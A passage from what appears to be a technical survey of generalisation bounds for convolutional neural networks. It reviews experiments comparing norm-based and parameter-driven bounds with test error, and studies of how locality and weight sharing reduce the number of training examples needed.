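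Graf and colleagues give exact values for a ResNet18 (an 18-layer residual network) that they trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They first removed batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and variance within each batch of images. Rescaling a batch that varies very little requires a large Lipschitz constant, which the theory handles badly. Removing batch normalisation noticeably raised the test error, so these networks are weaker than those a practitioner would use.

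On CIFAR-10, the norm-driven bound was $1.0\times10^{10}$ and the generalisation gap was 0.24. On Tiny ImageNet, the bound was $4.5\times10^{13}$ and the gap was 0.62. The parameter-driven bounds were 880 and 1,100, respectively.

If the norms stay fixed and we ignore logarithms, each bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images. Reducing $10^{10}$ to 1 therefore takes $10^{20}$ times as many images, or $5\times10^{24}$ instead of 50,000. Reducing 880 to 1 takes about 770,000 times as many, or 39 billion. Because the error bound contains $2R$, we need four times as many images as this before it falls below 1. We would need about 2.7 trillion images for the parameter-driven bound to match the gap of 0.24 that the network reached with 50,000.

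### What makes the numbers so large

The product over the layers explains most of the difference in the norm-driven bound between the datasets. The median spectral norm of the ResNet18's layers was 1.63 on CIFAR-10 and 3.05 on Tiny ImageNet. If each of the eight residual blocks has two layers with the median norm and a shortcut with Lipschitz constant 1, the bound on a block's Lipschitz constant on CIFAR-10 is $1+1.63^2=3.66$, and the product over the eight blocks is about 32,000. On Tiny ImageNet, the bound for each block is 10.3 and the product is about 127 million, which is 4,000 times larger. The full norm-driven bound was 4,500 times larger on Tiny ImageNet. Training also moved the weights about five times as far on that dataset, but the margin threshold was about twice as large, which partly offset the effect on the bound.

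The same estimate gives a rough breakdown of the $10^{10}$ for CIFAR-10:

- The product of the blocks' Lipschitz bounds contributes about 32,000.
- The constants, the logarithms and the sum over 17 trained layers, divided by the square root of the sample size, contribute about 160.
- The remaining factor of about 2,000 comes from the length of the images and the distance from initialisation, both relative to the margin.

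Even if the product were 1, the bound would still be about 300,000. The margin does little to compensate for the product. With a product of 32,000, an image of length 1 could have scores in the tens of thousands, but this network's margin threshold was only 11.2.

Graf and colleagues also measured networks with only two layers, where depth can hardly matter. They trained these on CIFAR-100 with 1,024 filters, each as large as the whole image, so the first layer was in effect fully connected. The networks classified 99.8% of the training images correctly but only 29% of the test images. The norm-driven bound was 3.5 million. The norms, image lengths and margin together contributed a factor of 376,000. The numerical constant contributed a factor of 48, and the logarithm of the number of weights contributed a factor of 4. The dependence on sample size, including its own logarithm, divided the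 product by 21.

For the same networks, the bound that Ledent and colleagues proved in 2019 was 94 million. Its norm factor was almost the same, at 350,000, but its constant was 768 and its logarithmic factor was 7. The two bounds differ almost entirely in their constants and logarithms, so the gap between them is little evidence of which proof describes convolution better.

The result changed when Graf and colleagues used 3 by 3 filters followed by max pooling over the whole map. The 2019 proof accounts better for pooling, and its norm factor was now 16 times smaller than theirs. But its constant is 16 times larger, which cancelled the advantage. The final values were 17 million and 10 million.

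Spatial size matters most for bounds that treat a convolution as one large matrix. In the first layer of the six-layer network, each filter acts at 256 positions, so the general covering bound multiplies the total filter length by 256, while the norm-driven bound multiplies it by about 3. The difference is smaller in later layers because the map is smaller. If the ratio of filter length to spectral norm were the same in every layer, counting filters repeatedly would make the general bound about 14 times larger for the whole network. Counting each filter once removes this factor, but the product of Lipschitz bounds in the ResNet18 is more than 2,000 times larger than that factor.

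### Training with limits on the norms

A network may not need a large norm to be accurate, since ordinary training does not try to keep the bound small. To find out how much of the norm a network needs, Graf and colleagues trained the ResNet18 again with two limits on every layer, one on the spectral norm and one on the distance from initialisation. After every fifteenth update, they moved the weights to the nearest values that satisfied one limit, then to the nearest that satisfied the other. They tried many combinations of limits and looked for the strictest one that did not increase the test error.

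Graf and colleagues could limit every spectral norm to 0.8 on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 0.21, compared with 0.24 without limits, and the norm-driven bound fell from $1.0\times10^{10}$ to $1.8\times10^8$. In the estimate with eight equal blocks, the product falls from 32,000 to 52, a factor of about 600. The bound fell by a factor of only about 56 because the margin threshold also fell, from 11.2 to 1. With limits, the network no longer fitted every training image, so Graf and colleagues chose its threshold to give both networks the same average ramp loss.

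The lower test error is weak evidence that the limits improve accuracy, because Graf and colleagues chose the limits using the test images and ran each combination only once. There is better evidence that the limits do little harm, since a range of fairly strict limits preserved accuracy. The gap between training and test error also shrank from 0.24 to 0.15, but mostly because the training error rose from 0 to 0.06.

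Graf and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with their eleven-layer network, which has no shortcuts. They replaced its strides with max pooling and trained it with and without limits. On CIFAR-10, both versions had a training error of 0 and a test error of 0.17, so the gap was the same, but the norm-driven bound was 1,800 times larger without limits.

The table lists the computed values. The last row gives the separate bound of Galanti and colleagues, discussed below.

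| Network | Data | Norm-based bound | Parameter-driven bound | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, strides | CIFAR-10 | Above 1 | Above 1 | 0.28 |
| 11 layers, strides | CIFAR-10 | Above 1 | Above 1 | 0.22 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 880 | 0.24 |
| ResNet18, norms limited | CIFAR-10 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 780 | 0.15 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 930 | 0.54 |
| ResNet18, norms limited | CIFAR-100 | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 790 | 0.16 |
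| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 1,100 | 0.62 |
| ResNet18, norms limited | Tiny ImageNet | 8.9 × 10⁸ | 890 | 0.21 |
| 11 layers, pooling | CIFAR-10 | 1.2 × 10¹² | 810 | 0.17 |
| 11 layers, pooling, norms limited | CIFAR-10 | 6.6 × 10⁸ | 690 | 0.17 |
| 11 layers, pooling | CIFAR-100 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 920 | 0.47 |
| 11 layers, pooling, norms limited | CIFAR-100 | 6.6 × 10⁸ | 690 | 0.43 |
| 2 layers, 1,024 filters | CIFAR-100 | 3.5 × 10⁶ | – | 0.71 |
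| 3 convolutional layers, 2 by 2 filters | MNIST | Close to 1 | – | Graph only |

With limits, the norm-driven values for the ResNet18 on the three datasets differ by a factor of 5 instead of 4,500. Graf and colleagues conclude that a harder dataset mainly leads to more unneeded norm. This unneeded norm barely affects the parameter-driven bound, which the limits reduce only from 880 to 780 on CIFAR-10. The parameter-driven bound is tighter than the norm-driven one but less informative about how training changed the weights.

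The bound is $6.6\times10^8$ for both eleven-layer networks with limits, because they have the same limits and the same margin threshold. Yet the gap is 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100. A bound this large is compatible with any gap, so it cannot explain why one network has a smaller gap than the other, or why both gaps are well below 1. It also does not show whether the proof is loose or the class contains networks that generalise badly.

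### A bound close to 1 on handwritten digits

Galanti and colleagues came much closer to a useful bound by choosing an easier setting. On MNIST, they trained networks with 2 by 2 filters, stride 1 and a fully connected last layer. They replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with the squared loss, which compares the scores with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They also used weight decay and weight normalisation, which trains the length and direction of a weight vector separately.

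For networks with three convolutional layers, they describe their bound as "surprisingly close to 1". The widest of these networks has 1,000 channels and more than 8 million weights, so $\sqrt{p/m}$ alone is about 13 for 50,000 images. Their bound changed little with the number of channels. The other bounds they compared, including those of Golowich and colleagues and of Graf and colleagues, were much larger on the same networks.

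The choice of loss probably matters a lot. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores grow, so training continues to increase the norms after the network has fitted every image. The squared loss has a fixed target, so it doesn't drive this growth. An earlier large-scale study that used cross-entropy found that norm-based bounds were extremely loose and negatively correlated with the test error. Galanti and colleagues suggest that norm growth under cross-entropy could explain the negative correlation. Their own bound close to 1 is consistent with the constrained training of Graf and colleagues, where networks with smaller norms also reached the same accuracy.

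Depth and filter size also affect the bound, because it contains the product of the filter widths. This product is 8 for three layers of 2 by 2 filters and 27 for three layers of 3 by 3 filters. When Galanti and colleagues increased the depth from four layers to nine, their bound grew exponentially, but more slowly than Golowich and colleagues' bound.

"Close to 1" is also imprecise. The vertical axis of their graphs covers 55 doublings, so a bound of 4 would look close to 1. A bound just below 1 would still allow an error of 0.9, the rate from guessing among ten digits. MNIST is an easy dataset, and even the much simpler model of Zhang and colleagues made few errors on it. Galanti and colleagues say that their bounds are not practical in general.

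### Partial evaluations

Some experiments test only one step of a proof or one part of a formula. Pitas, Vandergheynst and Davies (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted the 2017 PAC-Bayes proof to convolutional layers. For a convolutional layer with filter width $q$, $a$ input channels and $b$ output channels, they show that the noise in this proof, with standard deviation $\sigma$, has a spectral norm of about

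$$\sigma\,q\,(\sqrt a+\sqrt b),$$

up to logarithmic terms. The general proof uses the full width of the layer instead.

For ten layers of 3 by 3 filters with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 map, this step lowers the limit on the noise in each layer from about $1{,}400\,\sigma$ to $62\,\sigma$, with the logarithms included, and so makes the bound about 22 times smaller. To check the formula, Pitas and colleagues generated random one-dimensional convolutions and averaged their spectral norms over 100 draws. The norm grew with the number of channels as the formula predicted, apart from logarithmic factors. The improvement is small compared with the product of spectral norms, which remains in the bound.

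Ledent, Alves and Lei trained eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with every spectral norm limited to 1, which removed the effect of the product of spectral norms. They varied the width of the fully connected layers from 100 to 1,000 and set the margin threshold so that requiring it lowered accuracy by only 1%. Their low-rank bound was smaller than the others they tested and grew more slowly with width. The singular values of the trained weights support their explanation, since the wider layers were closer to low rank.

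Ledent, Alves and Lei computed only the main term of each bound, without constants or logarithms, so these values are not limits on an error rate. In the two-layer comparison by Graf and colleagues, the constants and logarithms multiplied to about 190 for one bound and 5,500 for the other. Leaving out factors this large can change which of two bounds is smaller. Ledent, Alves and Lei also trained only one network for each width, so the results do not show how much the values vary between training runs.

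*Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (Long and Sedghi, 2019) leaves the constant in its theorem unspecified, so Galanti and colleagues set it to 1 for their comparison. Even then, the factor $\sqrt{p/m}$ would be about 10 for the eleven-layer network with 5.3 million weights, before accounting for the distance from initialisation.

Long and Sedghi measured how the generalisation gap varies with the quantities in their bound, but did not compute the bound itself. They trained ten-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of channels, learning rates and batch sizes, and averaged over five random starts for each setting. The gap increased with the distance from initialisation but barely changed as they added weights to networks that were already large. Their bound grows with both the distance and the number of weights. They suggest that these two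 effects offset each other, because the weights of the larger networks eventually moved less far from their starting values.

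## Controlled experiments: does the bound move with the test error?

Even a bound of $10^{10}$, which is too large to certify an error rate, could help explain generalisation if it rose and fell with the test error. We can test this by ignoring the constants and checking whether networks with larger bounds also make more mistakes. An early comparison favoured norm-based bounds, but later experiments, which varied the training in more ways, mostly did not.

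### True labels and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and again with random labels, and compared the margins on the training images. The raw margins had similar distributions in both cases. The team then normalised each margin by dividing it by the complexity term of their bound, leaving out the term's constants, logarithms and margin threshold.

Larger normalised margins give a smaller bound. The network trained on true labels had clearly larger normalised margins, so the bound distinguishes a network that generalises from one that has memorised its labels.

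Normalised margins also converged during training. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but the margins grew with it. The normalised margins were much larger on MNIST than on the harder CIFAR-10. The measure was less convincing on CIFAR-100, where they were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100. But even the two-layer networks of Graf and colleagues classified 29% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, against 1% for guessing, whereas no network can beat guessing on random labels.

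These experiments used one architecture, one optimiser and one learning rate, and mainly varied the data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) warns that conclusions from experiments with randomised labels may not carry over to ordinary training. When Bartlett and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the weight decay, the normalised margins did not visibly change.

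### Larger training sets

More training data usually lowers the test error, so an informative bound should fall too. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) tested this on fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units, trained on between 128 and 32,768 MNIST digits. The networks were trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a batch size of one, meaning that the weights were updated after each image. Training stopped once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, to make the margins comparable across sample sizes.

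The table gives the fitted growth rates for $m$ training images and the change they imply over the whole range.

| Quantity | Growth rate | Change from 128 to 32,768 images |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | $m^{-0.43}$ | 11 times smaller |
| Distance from initialisation | At least $m^{0.4}$ | At least 9 times larger |
| Product of spectral norms | $m$ | 256 times larger |
| Covering and PAC-Bayes bounds of 2017 | At least $m^{0.68}$ | At least 43 times larger |

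The bounds grow at roughly the rate the other rates imply. The product of spectral norms contributes an exponent of 1, and the division by $\sqrt m$ subtracts 0.5. The bounds also contain each layer's distance from its starting weights, divided by its spectral norm. If all five layers grow equally, each spectral norm grows like $m^{0.2}$, so this ratio adds about 0.2, for a total of 0.7. A parameter-counting bound for the same networks would have shrunk by a factor of 16, because the number of weights does not change with the sample size.

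Nagarajan and Kolter found that changing the margin threshold did not remove the growth. They also looked for a better reference point than the starting weights. A bound could measure distances from the centre of a small region if training on different samples always ended there, but two networks with the same starting weights, trained on separate samples, also ended up farther apart as the sample size increased.

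These results come from fully connected networks and an unusually small batch size. The bounds grew less with larger batches, so their growth depends on how the network is trained.

### Thousands of convolutional networks

Jiang and colleagues ran a much broader test on convolutional networks. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 using all 2,187 combinations of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. With five repetitions and a further set trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

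Every network was trained until its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so 0.01 corresponds to a probability of 99%. Without a common stopping point, differences in the training loss alone could have predicted the gap.

Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by checking, for every pair of networks, whether the one with the larger value also had the larger generalisation gap. They summarised the results with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an uninformative one and −1 for a reversed one. They also computed the correlation for networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. A measure that reflects only depth would score 0.36 on all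 pairs but 0.11 on this average.

| Measure | All pairs | Average over single settings | Depth only | Dropout only | Weight decay only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 | −0.07 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 | −0.67 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.52 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
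| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 | 0 |

The spectral-norm bound ranked about 77% of all pairs in the wrong order, and its correlation was negative for all seven settings. It did worst on depth. Deeper networks in this collection usually had smaller gaps, but each extra layer adds another factor to the product of spectral norms. Measuring the weights from zero instead of from their starting values improved the correlation but left it negative.

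Increasing dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, also usually reduced the gap but increased the norms. Overall, the gap tended to shrink as the Frobenius distance from initialisation grew, even among networks trained without weight decay. Long and Sedghi had found that the gap grew with the distance in their ten-layer networks, so the sign of this relation depends on which networks one compares.

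The path norm did better, with a positive correlation for all seven settings. To compute it, we square every weight, feed in an image whose pixels are all 1, add up the outputs and take the square root. The path norm depends on how the layers combine, while a product of norms treats each layer separately. For comparison, the true gap with random noise of two percentage points added had a correlation of 0.71 on all pairs.

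A measure that moves against the test error this consistently still contains information about it. In a test that ignored the direction of the relation, the spectral-norm bound scored higher than the other norm-based measures, mostly because it varies with depth. Reversing the bound's ranking would give a better predictor, but the theorem does not explain why networks with larger norms should generalise better.

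### Failures that an average hides

An average can hide a setting in which a measure always fails. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) argues that a theory of generalisation should work in every setting within its scope. Suppose a measure always predicts the effect of 90 changes correctly and always gets another 10 wrong. Its average error is 10%, but its worst-case error is 100%.

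They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training-set sizes. For each change in a single setting, they trained ten networks with the old value and ten with the new one, then compared all 100 pairs. They ignored differences in the generalisation gap too small to distinguish from noise. In total, they evaluated 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs. For every measure, there was at least one change whose effect it always predicted wrongly.

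This is a harsh standard, since one failure among many changes is enough to give the worst possible score. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also looked at each kind of change separately:

- For training-set size, most measures predicted the direction correctly. The product of Frobenius norms sometimes rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
- For depth, many measures failed in most comparisons. Some PAC-Bayes measures did better.
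- For width, only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise, and every measure had a worst-case error close to 100%.
- For learning rate, norm-based measures did better than the others.

Nagarajan and Kolter found that a bound can grow with the size of the training set, but in this larger collection bounds usually did not.

The results of the two large studies differ in places. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that predicted the effect of depth much better than chance on average, while Jiang and colleagues found several. Most of the networks Jiang and colleagues trained used dropout, while those Dziugaite and colleagues trained did not, and the ranges of the settings also differed. In both studies, spectral measures did poorly on average and the path norm did fairly well.

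### Changing one training setting

In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) tested whether a measure stays roughly constant when the test error does. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They then changed only the optimiser or only the learning rate.

Under SGD with momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about 100,000 for the smallest training set and fell steadily as the set grew. Under Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, the path norm at the same learning rate was near 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction. With Adam at 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error barely changed between the three versions.

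In a separate experiment on 10,000 MNIST images, ResNet-50 had a test error of 2.2% and a path norm of 2,980 when trained with SGD, and a test error of 1.6% and a path norm of 0.17 when trained with Adam. Zhang and Louis then scrambled the pixels at random, which destroyed the signal. With SGD, the test error rose to 46%, close to guessing in this experiment, but the path norm fell to 117. Judged by path norm, the SGD network trained on scrambled images would wrongly be expected to generalise better than the one trained on the original images.

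Norms of individual layers were also unstable. When DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, was trained with SGD, the Frobenius distance from initialisation fell steadily as the amount of data grew. With Adam, it fell and then rose, although the accuracy was similar.

Even the effect of random labels on the path norm depended on the learning rate. Zhang and Louis randomised a growing share of the labels in a two-class version of FashionMNIST. With SGD, the path norm fell as the labels became noisier at a learning rate of 0.001, but rose at 0.1. Bartlett and colleagues used a different measure, so this does not contradict their result, but it shows why a comparison at one learning rate is weak evidence.

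To measure the instability more systematically, Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They then compared pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. The table shows the factor by which each measure differed in the median pair on CIFAR-10. Network-in-Network is a much shallower convolutional network than ResNet-50.

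| Measure | Network-in-Network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 | 1 |
| Inverse of the margin | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Path norm | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spectral distance from initialisation | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 29 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Product of spectral norms | 38 | 2 × 10²³ |

The path norm varied much less here than in the most striking examples. The products over layers varied enormously in the deeper network because small differences in each layer multiply, so a factor of 2.9 per layer becomes about $2\times10^{23}$ over 50 layers. Dividing the product of spectral norms by the margin hardly reduced the spread. Random seeds did not explain the spread, since runs with different settings differed much more than runs that differed only in seed.

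One explanation is that different optimisers tend to find different solutions among the many that fit the data. Zhang and Louis point to linear regression, where a given norm of the solution can grow steadily with the sample size or level off, depending on which other norm the solution minimises. They suggest that changing the optimiser has a similar effect in deep networks.

Different optimisers can find different functions, so a measure could reasonably be expected to respond to the optimiser. Zhang and Louis accept this, which is why they compare runs with nearly equal test errors. Stability alone also doesn't make a measure useful. The number of weights is perfectly stable in the table, but it correlated with generalisation in the wrong direction in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

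These results are consistent with the theorems, since an upper bound can be close to the test error for one network and far above it for another. But if the bound changes by many orders of magnitude while the test error stays the same, it mostly reflects something other than generalisation.

### Rescaling the weights without changing the output

In some networks, the norms can change without changing the function. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, whose predictions depend only on the direction of its weight vector, so doubling the vector's length does not affect its error. The length appears in the bound only because the training rule minimises it for a fixed margin.

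Normalisation layers, such as batch normalisation, produce the same effect in deep networks. If we double the weights before such a layer, the layer cancels the change. Zhang and Louis use this to construct two training runs that compute the same function at every step, even though the weights in one grow exponentially.

The construction works because larger weights make the loss less sensitive to a given change. If all weights are $c$ times larger, the gradient is $c$ times smaller, but the matching step must be $c$ times longer. The learning rate must therefore be $c^2$ times larger. Raising the learning rate exponentially and adjusting the weight decay at each step keeps the two runs equivalent. If the weights grow by an extra 0.1% per step, they are about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 steps. Zhang and Louis tested this on fully connected networks with normalisation layers, trained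 on MNIST. The path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed close to 10%.

This objection is decisive against using raw norms in normalised networks, but weaker against the margin bounds themselves. In a ReLU network without normalisation, dividing by the margin cancels any such rescaling. In a normalised network, a correct bound must also include the Lipschitz constant of the normalisation step, which shrinks as the weights grow. At test time, batch normalisation is a fixed linear operation, so we can merge it into the convolution before it, and the merged weights do not change under this rescaling. The same caution applies to the products in the table above, because the standard ResNet-50 contains batch normalisation.

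*Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) measures how unevenly the curvature of the loss is spread over different directions in weight space. The measure is designed to stay the same when we enlarge one layer of a ReLU network and shrink another by the same factor. The paper reports a strong correlation with generalisation, but the measure uses curvature instead of weight norms, so this result does not support the norm-based bounds.

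### Does the cross-entropy loss explain the failures?

Galanti and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy loss could explain the negative correlations Jiang and colleagues found, because training with it keeps increasing the norms after the network has fitted the training images. The norms may then reflect how long training continued rather than how hard the data were to fit.

There is good evidence that such growth occurs. Bartlett and colleagues saw the product of spectral norms rise after the gap had levelled off. In Zhang and Louis's experiments, the Frobenius norm of ResNet-50 kept rising under Adam after the network had fitted every training image, but it stayed almost constant under SGD with momentum.

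When Galanti and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay in their MNIST experiments with the squared loss, their bound and some of the other bounds fell together with the generalisation gap. In the cross-entropy experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the spectral-norm bound had almost no correlation with the gap when only weight decay changed. The contrast supports the explanation, but the two studies also differ in data, architectures and range of weight decay.

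Norm growth after a network fits its training data cannot account for all the failures, however. Jiang and colleagues stopped every network at about the same loss, so the larger norms did not come from training to a lower loss. Reaching a loss of 0.01 requires some growth beyond a perfect fit, because the margin must be about 6.8 if the nine wrong classes have equal scores, but this requirement was the same for all networks. In Zhang and Louis's matched-error comparison, training stopped either at 100% training accuracy or at a loss of 0.01, and the products of norms still varied enormously.

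Nagarajan and Kolter also trained networks with the squared loss, and the distance from initialisation still grew with the number of training images, although this loss does not push the weights towards infinity. This distance is only one part of the bounds, but the result shows that norms can grow with the sample size for reasons other than cross-entropy.

Changing the loss does not fix the problem with depth either, because Galanti and colleagues' bound grew exponentially with depth even under the squared loss.

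## Architecture comparisons: what locality and weight sharing contribute

In the random-label study, convolutional networks trained on true labels had much higher test accuracy than fully connected networks of similar size, although both kinds fitted every training image. Norm-based bounds have not explained this difference, but we can study it by comparing architectures.

A locally connected network is a useful intermediate case between a fully connected network and a convolutional one. Each unit reads a small patch, as in a convolutional network, but has its own weights. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) describes all three types in one notation. In a fully connected layer, the weight $w_{ij}$ from input $j$ to unit $i$ can take any value. In a locally connected layer, it is zero unless $i$ and $j$ are close. A convolutional layer adds the constraint that the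 weight depends only on the difference $i-j$. In the earlier example with four inputs and a two-weight filter, the fully connected layer has twelve free weights, a locally connected layer would have six, and the convolutional layer has two.

### Estimating a single filter

*How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional or Recurrent Neural Network?* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2018) analyses a simple convolutional network. One filter with $q$ weights slides over $d$ inputs, and the network adds up the results. Each label is the output of such a network with an unknown filter, plus random noise. The learner picks the filter with the smallest squared error on the training data.

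Ignoring logarithms and the noise level, reaching a typical error of $\varepsilon$ then takes about $q/\varepsilon^2$ examples, while learning an arbitrary linear function of the $d$ inputs takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$. With $q = 27$ weights and $d = 3{,}072$ inputs, the arbitrary linear function takes about 114 times as many examples.

This result also scales better than a norm-based bound. A norm-based bound on the squared error shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ for $m$ examples, so it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ examples. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples instead of 100, and the larger number also grows with the size of the weights. Du and colleagues get the better rate by assuming that the labels come from a convolutional filter, which norm-based bounds do not assume.

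Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that the comparison does not prove that a fully connected network needs more examples on the same task. The $d/\varepsilon^2$ figure is for learning all linear functions, and a shared filter can produce only a few of these. A fully connected network might need fewer examples to learn just those few.

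### A symmetry that makes fully connected networks slow to learn

A wide enough fully connected network can compute the same function as any convolutional network if some of its weights are zero and others are equal. A proof that the fully connected network needs more training examples must therefore take the training algorithm into account. Li and colleagues do this with a symmetry argument.

The first layer of a fully connected network computes inner products between weight vectors and images. If we rotate all the images and all the initial weight vectors in the same way, these products stay the same. The rotation here mixes the pixel values, treated as a vector, and does not turn the picture. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training images to the weight vectors, so throughout training the weights remain rotated copies of those we would get from the unrotated images. Rotating Gaussian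 initial weights does not change their distribution, so even if we rotate only the images, the network performs equally well on average. This holds for reflections as well as rotations, for any depth and width, and for stochastic gradient descent with momentum or weight decay.

In one example task, each image has 1,000 pixels. One random pixel is $+1$ or $-1$, the rest are 0, and the label is the sign of the non-zero pixel. After 400 training examples, at least 600 pixels have been 0 in every image. Flipping the sign of one of these pixels is a reflection that leaves every training image unchanged but turns the test image where that pixel is $+1$ into the one where it is $-1$, which has the opposite label. A fully connected network must therefore treat the two images alike, so it is wrong half the time on unseen pixels and at least 30% of the time overall. A convolutional network with a one-weight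 filter and summed outputs can learn the task from a single example.

In a harder task, an image consists of $2d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the label indicates which half has the larger sum of squares. Li and colleagues prove that a fully connected network trained with this symmetry needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to get below a certain fixed error, while the number needed by a suitable two-layer convolutional network does not depend on $d$. Because of the symmetry, the fully connected network must learn every rotated version of the task equally well. Specifying each version takes about $d^2/2$ numbers, and each label provides at most one bit of information. The convolutional network has only a few weights to learn, and gradient descent on its last layer is enough.

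They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images labelled by which of two colour channels had the larger norm. The convolutional networks consistently did better than the fully connected ones.

Adam does not have the full rotation symmetry, because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. But shuffling the pixels of all images in the same way still makes no difference to a fully connected network trained with it. Li and colleagues use this in a texture task on a ring of $d$ pixels, where the network must tell whether two white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ examples to reach an error of 25%, or about 100 for 1,024 pixels. A convolutional network that fits its training data needs only nine for a perfect result with 99% confidence, because its architecture already encodes which pixels are neighbours, which the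 fully connected network has to learn from examples.

### Separating the two savings

*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task that separates the effect of locality from that of weight sharing. Each image has $k$ patches of $q$ numbers each. One random patch contains a fixed but unknown pattern, multiplied by $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is that sign. The whole image also contains Gaussian noise.

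All three networks have one hidden layer with $k$ units and an activation function that sets small values to zero. The lower limits hold for any training algorithm with the symmetries natural to the architecture, such as gradient descent from Gaussian initial weights. The upper limits are for a specific form of gradient descent with two steps. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and a common factor for the noise. The example has 64 patches of 4 by 4 colour pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

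| Network | Examples needed | For $k=64$, $q=48$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | At least $k^2q$ | 197,000 |
| Locally connected | At least $kq$, at most $k(k+q)$ | 3,100 to 7,200 |
| Convolutional | At most $k+q$ | 112 |

In a convolutional network, every example helps to train the same filter. Without weight sharing, a network must learn the pattern separately for each of the $k$ patches, and each patch contains the pattern in only one of every $k$ examples. A locally connected network has to find $q$ numbers for each patch. A fully connected network's architecture does not specify which inputs form a patch, so the network has to find a direction in the space of all $kq$ inputs for each patch.

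Locality and weight sharing each provably reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of at least $kq/(k+q)$, which is 27 in the example. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the term $k+q$ comes from their analysis of gradient descent and would ideally be $q$. Each factor would then be $k$, or 64.

This task favours weight sharing more than real images do. Its pattern is equally likely to appear in any patch, while photographs often show the main object near the centre. The task also has only one pattern, which always fits exactly into a patch.

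### Removing one property at a time

*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) tested locality and weight sharing on real images. The study trained a deep network with eight convolutional layers and a shallow one with a single convolutional layer, each followed by two fully connected layers. It then removed weight sharing from the convolutional layers, and then locality as well. The table gives test accuracies after 4,000 passes through the training data.

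| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 million | 89.8% | 62.3% | 95.9% |
| Deep, locally connected | 3.42 million | 86.1% | 55.7% | 95.9% |
| Deep, fully connected | 256 million | 63.6% | 35.5% | 91.0% |
| Shallow, convolutional | 138 million | 87.1% | 62.5% | 93.4% |
| Shallow, locally connected | 147 million | 85.9% | 62.0% | 94.0% |
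| Shallow, fully connected | 256 million | 78.6% | 51.4% | 91.8% |

In every case, removing locality reduced accuracy much more than removing weight sharing. On CIFAR-10, the deep network lost 3.7 points without weight sharing and another 22.5 without locality. On SVHN, weight sharing made no difference to the deep network, and the shallow one did slightly better without it.

The shallow network gives the cleaner comparison because only its first layer changes. That layer has about 36,000 weights with sharing, 9.3 million without it and 118 million when fully connected. Removing weight sharing gave the layer 256 times as many weights but lowered performance on CIFAR-10 by only 1.2 points. The deep network probably exaggerates the effect of locality, because its fully connected version did worse than the shallow fully connected network on all three datasets and may have had other problems.

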